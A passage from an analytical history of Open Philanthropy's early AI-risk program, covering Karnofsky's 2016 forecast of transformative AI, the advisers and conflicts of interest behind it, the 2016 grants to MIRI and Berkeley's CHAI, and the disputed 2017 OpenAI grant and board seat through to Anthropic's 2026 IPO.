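Computing trends were weaker still. Forecasters usually tried to predict when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become affordable, but their estimates of the brain's power differed by many orders of magnitude. Depending on the method, the date had already passed or might be as late as 2087. Most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to thought software, rather than computing power, was the bottleneck.

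In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser also examined the complaint that AI researchers had always overpromised. He found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterward treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Karnofsky concluded that there had been too few false alarms to count heavily against his view, though he admitted there was a substantial chance that his team would have believed the early forecasts.

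A long series of conversations with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, persuaded him. They had spent several months listing "core open problems", important kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not managed to reproduce in machines. The project invited them and three other early-career researchers to a meeting at its offices, and the six kept revising the list together.

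They were trying to learn whether AI would need a huge number of specialized insights or only a few general ones. Recent progress in deep learning, which trains large networks on data, gave some support to the second possibility. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. DeepMind's Atari player had learned many games without separate tuning for each.

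The list of open problems was not clearly long, and many of the problems seemed as if they might share a solution. None clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky concluded that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI. He wrote that the views of people working on these problems, taken together, implied at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

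This is weak evidence for a number that shaped the project's priorities. Six people had failed to find a clear obstacle, but Karnofsky acknowledged that there could be many problems they had not thought of. He did not publish the list, leaving that decision to the researchers, and told readers he could not expect to convince them without it.

### What 25 conversations could show

Karnofsky and his colleagues also discussed their plans with AI researchers they did not know well, making a particular effort to find skeptics. When Karnofsky wrote his second post, they had requested 35 conversations and held 25. About three-quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students and junior researchers.

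They met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks but seemed generally supportive. A couple were highly skeptical, and a few prominent researchers who might have shared that view declined to talk. Karnofsky became slightly more positive about the cause as a result.

"Slightly" seems right. Even if all ten people who had not yet talked to the project were strong skeptics, they and the couple of skeptics it did meet would make up only about a third of the 35, so this group was not mostly hostile. But it was not a random sample of the field, and researchers have a reason to be polite to a possible funder. The conversations were also confidential and often short. They could have turned up a decisive objection to the plan and apparently did not, but polite agreement from people who had barely considered the subject is weak evidence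 that the 10% was right.

### The staff and the technical advisers

Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were technical advisers, not grantmaking staff. Open Philanthropy's *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015) lists Steinhardt as a science adviser to the project. Karnofsky described all three as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. They were relatively junior, but he considered them clearly at the cutting edge of their field.

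Dewey was the only staff member working on AI risk full time. He had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and at the Future of Life Institute, and had been a research associate at MIRI. Coefficient Giving says he was heavily involved in running the 2015 call for proposals that the project helped fund. By the end of April 2016, he had gone from contractor to program officer for AI risk.

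Several others gave the cause part of their time:

- Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, had joined around the end of 2014. He was a generalist who also worked on choosing causes in the life sciences, and he and Karnofsky both put significant time into AI risk in 2016.
- Luke Muehlhauser moved from MIRI to GiveWell on 1 June 2015. His subjects as a research analyst included forecasting and the social sciences.
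- Howie Lempel, one of the project's two representatives at the Puerto Rico conference, was already on the team at the start of 2015, working mainly on hiring and choosing causes.
- Helen Toner combined AI risk with managing the grant process. In his plans for 2017, Karnofsky named her as one of three people, with Beckstead and himself, who would continue to spend part of their time on AI risk.

When Muehlhauser (2015) announced his move in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, he promised to keep supporting MIRI "both financially and as a close advisor". This meant that while he studied AI forecasts for the project, he was also committed to helping a group that might apply to the project for money.

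### Was it an echo chamber?

Karnofsky listed this among his own reservations. He saw a risk that his closest advisers and the effective altruism movement were reinforcing his views, but he did not think it was fatal to his case. He argued that he had no access to equally detailed discussions elsewhere, and that it would be a mistake to discard what he had learned because it came from friends. Ideally, he would have brought together leading researchers from many parts of the field to make a joint forecast, but he thought this might take years, if they agreed at all.

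This is a good reason to listen to friends, but it doesn't make them independent of one another. The advisers listed the problems, judged how hard they were and supplied the probabilities. Karnofsky trusted them because he had known them for a long time, a basis for trust that outsiders could not share. The staff did little to correct for this, since Dewey, Beckstead and Muehlhauser had all worked for groups concerned about AI risk. Karnofsky considered the project's connections to such groups an advantage because he thought they would help it avoid mistakes in a sensitive field.

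The survey that Karnofsky gave little weight may be the best answer to the echo-chamber worry, because it shows that his estimate was not peculiar to his friends. Bostrom helped run it, but he and Müller chose the scientists by how often other researchers cited them. The scientists' median date for a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs was 2024, and their mean was 2034. Both dates fell within Karnofsky's 20 years, even though he considered such machines mostly a harder standard than transformative AI.

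### Could early research matter?

In June 2016 Karnofsky added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper by his three advisers and others that described safety problems researchers could already work on. By the following year, the program had a clearer theory of its goals. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) divided the dangers into misalignment risks, where AI systems do not reliably do what their operators want, and strategic risks, such as an arms race, which arise from how governments and companies react to the prospect of powerful AI.

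The program tried to address both risks by building fields of experts. Dewey argued that a funder can at least track whether a field is growing, whereas nobody can run several experiments on the future of civilization to see which grants work. He knew roughly how to build a field around misalignment, because universities already had people with the right skills. Researchers had also been easier to interest than he expected, so he thought the work looked more tractable than it had in 2016. For strategic risks, he admitted that the project was "not really sure how to build this field".

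Growth is a convenient but poor measure of progress on safety, because a field can grow quickly while working on the wrong problems. Dewey recognized that field building might turn out to be the wrong strategy.

There is better evidence against Karnofsky's old worry that early research would become irrelevant. Dewey singled out a joint project by OpenAI and DeepMind in which people rated an AI system's behavior and the system learned from the ratings. Developers later used this method to train ChatGPT and many other language models, so safety research from 2017 did carry over to much more powerful systems. It is weaker evidence for early philanthropy, since Dewey said Open Philanthropy had not funded the project or played a direct part in it. The method also helped make AI products more useful, and therefore more profitable, which makes it harder to judge whether it reduced the danger overall.

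### The forecast after ten years

Dewey restated the estimate as a more than 10% chance by 2036, so that the project would not always be predicting something 20 years away. Just over half of those 20 years have passed. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge. Karnofsky's detailed definition avoids some of this problem, and AI at the end of 2026 does not meet that definition.

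AI comes closest on scientific research, where it now does a growing share of the work at leading AI laboratories. But Karnofsky's standard was that AI do everything scientists do in developing a world-changing technology, with no human help, and current systems cannot yet replace the researchers.

AI is further from meeting the standard for jobs. Much of the world's work is physical, and AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* found that robotics had advanced more slowly than experts predicted, while text generation and coding had advanced faster. Doing the work that earns half of the world's wages may be easier than doing half of its jobs, because office work tends to pay better, but AI systems cannot yet do most office jobs unaided. Nor has AI-based surveillance or weaponry caused a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

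Still, a chance of at least 10% by 2036 now looks cautious. Karnofsky's reasoning has held up well, since one broad approach, deep learning, now produces systems that write code, prove theorems and hold conversations. His advisers had worried that progress might stall on unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabeled data, but today's language models get most of their abilities by learning to predict ordinary text.

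Yudkowsky (2025) made some of the sharpest recent criticism of Open Philanthropy in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, arguing that it expected AI too late, put the chance of ruin too low, and let these beliefs control its funding. His main target was a later report with a median date of 2050, not the 2016 posts. One commenter replied that many staff had expected AI sooner and that most of the safety funding was aimed at such scenarios. Dewey said in a 2017 talk that a major test for the program's work was whether it would be useful if human-level AI arrived within about 20 years, which supports the commenter's account of the early years.

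It is hard to show that the 2016 estimate has the same error, because "at least 10%" is compatible with a much higher chance. Karnofsky later gave a fuller forecast on his blog Cold Takes: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

No outcome by 2036 can prove the 10% forecast right or wrong. Suppose one forecaster had said 10% and another 50%. If transformative AI arrives in time, the result will favor the second forecaster by five to one. If it does not, the result will favor the first by 90 to 50, or less than two to one. To judge someone's 10% forecasts, you need many of them, so you can see whether about one in ten comes true. In 2015 Muehlhauser was confident that machines able to do nearly all human jobs would not exist within ten years, and he was right.

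## The first AI grants and the dispute over OpenAI

In August 2016, three months after Karnofsky's two posts on AI risk, the project granted $500,000 to MIRI and $5,555,550 to a new research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Seven months later it granted $30 million to OpenAI, and people still argue about whether the grant was a mistake.

### MIRI and Berkeley

Karnofsky had told donors in 2012 not to support MIRI. Four years later, the project asked for five of MIRI's best recent results so it could judge the group's research. Most dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Four technical advisers (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano) and eight outside academics reviewed the papers. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda,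 and staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

The advisers were unimpressed by all but one paper. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the possibility that had made AI risk a priority. MIRI had predicted that reviewers with so little time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made much progress. If so, the poor reviews are weaker evidence against the research than they seem, though they are not evidence in its favor.

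The staff thought they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and settled on $500,000 for one year. They doubted their own assessment, partly because Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. They also gave MIRI credit for writing about the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, but worried that its undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers more reluctant to work on AI risk. Some of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date.

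The Berkeley grant was an easier decision. It paid for five years of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Stuart Russell. Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) dates the center to 29 August. In its explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy argued that a well-funded center at a major university would help make AI safety a normal part of computer science and draw in more researchers. It knew of no mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was more focused on the risks. Russell thought the center could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, so the grant covered only part of what he could use. The staff also forecast a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the project's advisers.

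These grants and the roughly $1.2 million for the Future of Life Institute's program in 2015 total about $7.3 million. Lifeboat's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a news item from October 2016, gives a similar figure of "around $7.5 million". Karnofsky put all AI-risk grants in 2016 at about $11 million, which brings the total by the end of that year to about $12 million.

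### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory, founded in December 2015 by Musk, Sam Altman and others. It first approached the project about money for safety research. The project responded by proposing general support of $10 million a year for three years and a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. He and one other director, whom the project did not name, would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

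Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the money to do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It argued that AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that a leading AI laboratory would then probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on safety. The project knew of two laboratories that were clearly in the lead, OpenAI and DeepMind, and Google already owned DeepMind.

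The staff also found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead. They preferred to be in a position to respond to events rather than bet on any particular line of research. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to push for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems. The project worried about providing too much of some smaller grantees' budgets, but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI had other large sources of money.

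Open Philanthropy had earlier disagreed with OpenAI about openness. OpenAI emphasized distributing AI widely when it launched, and Open Philanthropy thought this might be dangerous if some breakthroughs needed to stay secure. By March 2017 it believed OpenAI had moved closer to its own view. Private messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, drawn largely from court documents, support this. In January 2016 the co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, although sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed. The exchange suggests that Open Philanthropy was right about the leaders' views on openness, but also that their public statements were an unreliable guide to their plans.

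The project published little reasoning for a grant of this size. Twelve reviewers had examined MIRI's papers before it received $500,000. For OpenAI, the staff listed visits, conversations with its leaders and discussions with advisers and other organizations, and wrote that communicating their full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult". Although a partnership is harder to review than a set of papers, the project could have published a numerical forecast, as it had for the Berkeley center.

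### Was the real price an endorsement?

Some observers thought Karnofsky's board seat was cheap, because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI was expected to have. The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman disagreed. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), he argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else from the deal, namely Open Philanthropy's public support. He worried that a year later, someone who wanted to help would see OpenAI on the list of AI-risk grants and take this as an endorsement or even as the consensus of the field. He was not very worried about readers who already followed AI safety.

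Hoffman also said the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI-safety grants combined. He was almost certainly right, since those grants totaled about $12 million through the end of 2016. He would have been wrong only if the project had granted another $18 million in the first few months of 2017, and there is no sign that it did. According to Hoffman, some readers saw the size of the grant as an insult to MIRI, which had received a sixtieth as much. Per year, OpenAI received 20 times as much as MIRI, because its grant covered three years and MIRI's covered one.

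In the comments, the blogger Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with the person who most strongly linked the two organizations, asked what evidence there was that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it had famous founders and was getting the staff it wanted. The blogger suggested that OpenAI would perhaps have given Karnofsky the seat for free but charged for it so that it could turn other groups away. Another commenter suggested that the grant might be partly meant to make AI safety respectable by keeping some distance from MIRI's abrasive style, and was unsure whether this was good.

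Hoffman answered that he was considering only the reasons Open Philanthropy had given, and that most of the other suggested reasons assumed it was misleading the public. This was a fair response to the more speculative suggestions.

The best reply was that a pledge of $1 billion is not the same as having $1 billion, so the $30 million might matter a great deal to OpenAI. Hoffman said this would only make things worse, because Open Philanthropy would be helping to expand an organization he believed was increasing the risk from AI.

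Later evidence supports what the commenter said about the money. According to an OpenAI blog post reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave the non-profit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. If the total was around $135 million, Open Philanthropy's grant was more than a fifth of it. The grant was also not much smaller than Musk's contribution, which KTVU's *Live updates* put at $38 million. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that expanding OpenAI's computing cluster from 600 to 5,000 graphics chips would cost at most $12 million for equipment, plus $5–6 million to run it over the following year. Open Philanthropy's $10 million for that year could have paid for more than half of that cost.

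That weakens Hoffman's original argument, which relied on the money being trivial, but makes his second worry more serious. The grant probably helped OpenAI do more research in 2017 and 2018. How much it sped up AI overall depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. Defenders of the grant have argued that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or turned to investors sooner. The emails make this plausible. In January 2018 another co-founder, Greg Brockman, told Musk that some of the people he was talking to were willing to donate and had a "very large appetite" for investing. If the defenders are right, the grant mostly gave OpenAI more time as a non-profit.

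Hoffman's prediction about the endorsement is harder to test. Many effective altruists did go to work at OpenAI, but it was also one of the most exciting places in the field, and nobody can say how many went because of the grant.

### The housemates

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano were researchers at OpenAI, advised the project, and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy counted its existing informal relationships with OpenAI as an advantage because they would make communication easier.

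These ties mattered because the project's view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the laboratories most worth joining was "based in large part" on its advisers' opinions. Two of the four people who had advised it on MIRI now worked for OpenAI. In the MIRI review, the staff had asked for newer papers partly to avoid any that Christiano might have worked on, but they described no similar precaution for OpenAI.

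The advisers were right about OpenAI's importance. It is now one of the strongest AI companies in the world, and KTVU put its value at $852 billion. The conflict of interest is more troubling for the judgment that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned" with Open Philanthropy. Friends on the staff can tell a funder a lot about an organization's research, but they may have the same reasons as the funder to think well of their bosses. Dario Amodei himself left OpenAI, and in 2021 he founded Anthropic with six other former employees. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the group had left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology.

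Publishing the ties gave critics what they needed to raise the problem. Five months later the project stopped publishing such disclosures.

### What the board seat achieved

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. The clearest glimpse of how he used his position is in an email made public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In late summer 2017, OpenAI's founders were discussing whether to turn it into a for-profit company. On 22 September, Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk, wrote that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI remained a non-profit, but had not firmly committed. Altman mentioned $100 million.

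Zilis testified about these negotiations at the trial in Oakland in May 2026, as Local News Matters (2026) reported. Her email is secondhand evidence, but if it is accurate, Karnofsky was trying to influence OpenAI's governance within six months of the grant, as he had said he would. He does not seem to have decided the outcome. Two days before the email, Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk they feared the new structure would let him alone control advanced AI, and Musk had broken off the talks.

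OpenAI created a for-profit company in March 2019 anyway. Its draft announcement in *OpenAI Email Archives* lists Karnofsky among the non-profit's directors. The non-profit's board kept control, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. One would expect a safety-minded director to want such limits, but the public record does not show what part Karnofsky played in them. OpenAI completed its conversion to a for-profit in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

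Karnofsky left the board because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to launch Anthropic, a competitor. Toner, who had managed the project's grant process, joined the board later that year, although the 2017 grant had promised a seat only to Karnofsky. She was among the directors who fired Altman on 17 November 2023, accusing him of not being "consistently candid". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts how a revolt by employees and pressure from investors brought him back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him, including Toner, left.

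The trial added some detail about why they had acted. Sutskever, who was also on the board, testified that he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Musk's lawyers used their testimony and Toner's to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The advisory jury nevertheless sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

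Open Philanthropy had justified the partnership by arguing that influence over OpenAI would be most valuable if powerful AI arrived soon. Karnofsky gave up the board seat the year before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. Directors who shared some of his concerns later removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but found that they needed the consent of employees and investors to make the decision last. It would be unfair to blame a three-year grant for everything that happened in 2023. Open Philanthropy's forecast about OpenAI was excellent, but it overestimated how long a board seat would give it influence there.

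In 2017 the project planned yearly informal reviews and a more thorough one after three years, before deciding whether to renew the grant. It did not promise to publish them, and none seems to have appeared. The later grants to the same three organizations give some indication of what happened. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI despite its earlier doubts, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a larger second grant to Russell's center.

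| Grantee | First grant | Next grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | $500,000 for one year, August 2016 | $3.75 million over three years, 2017 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5,555,550 over five years, August 2016 | $11,955,246 over five years, January 2021 |
| OpenAI | $30 million over three years, March 2017 | None |

*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* article reporting that Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. This is stronger evidence of a falling-out than the lack of a second grant, which may only mean that OpenAI no longer needed donations, since it had investors from 2019. The project had intended to ask how well it and OpenAI's leaders agreed about the risks of AI, and the reported falling-out suggests that by the end they agreed much less than it had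 hoped.

It had also intended to ask whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did. People sympathetic to the grant have said that it led to improvements they cannot describe for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot check whether this is true.

Karnofsky discussed the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that faster progress in AI was bad, all else being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he called it "highly debatable" that OpenAI had made the world worse, and thought that a company in its place would probably have cared less about the risks. He also said the grant was not a simple donation, since much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. This is a reasonable defense of the original plan, though he named no decision that had turned out differently because he was there.

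### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Several people behind the project's early AI work are now tied to Anthropic. Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* lists Olah and Daniela Amodei among its other co-founders. Karnofsky works there, and Moskovitz was an early investor and a non-voting observer on its board. When the company went public on 19 November 2026, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objected to the wealth and influence the share sale gave effective altruists, and mocked the Amodeis for playing down their ties to the movement. An Anthropic spokesperson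 replied to the safety critics that the company was showing that a developer can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, which would force its rivals to compete on safety. This is a bolder version of the 2017 case for OpenAI, since the safety advocates now run the laboratory instead of holding one seat on its board. Moskovitz, who has helped pay for both attempts, no longer sounds convinced. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares, now worth billions of dollars, to a non-profit that their spokesman declined to name. According to the article Matrice Jacobine excerpted, Moskovitz said that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.
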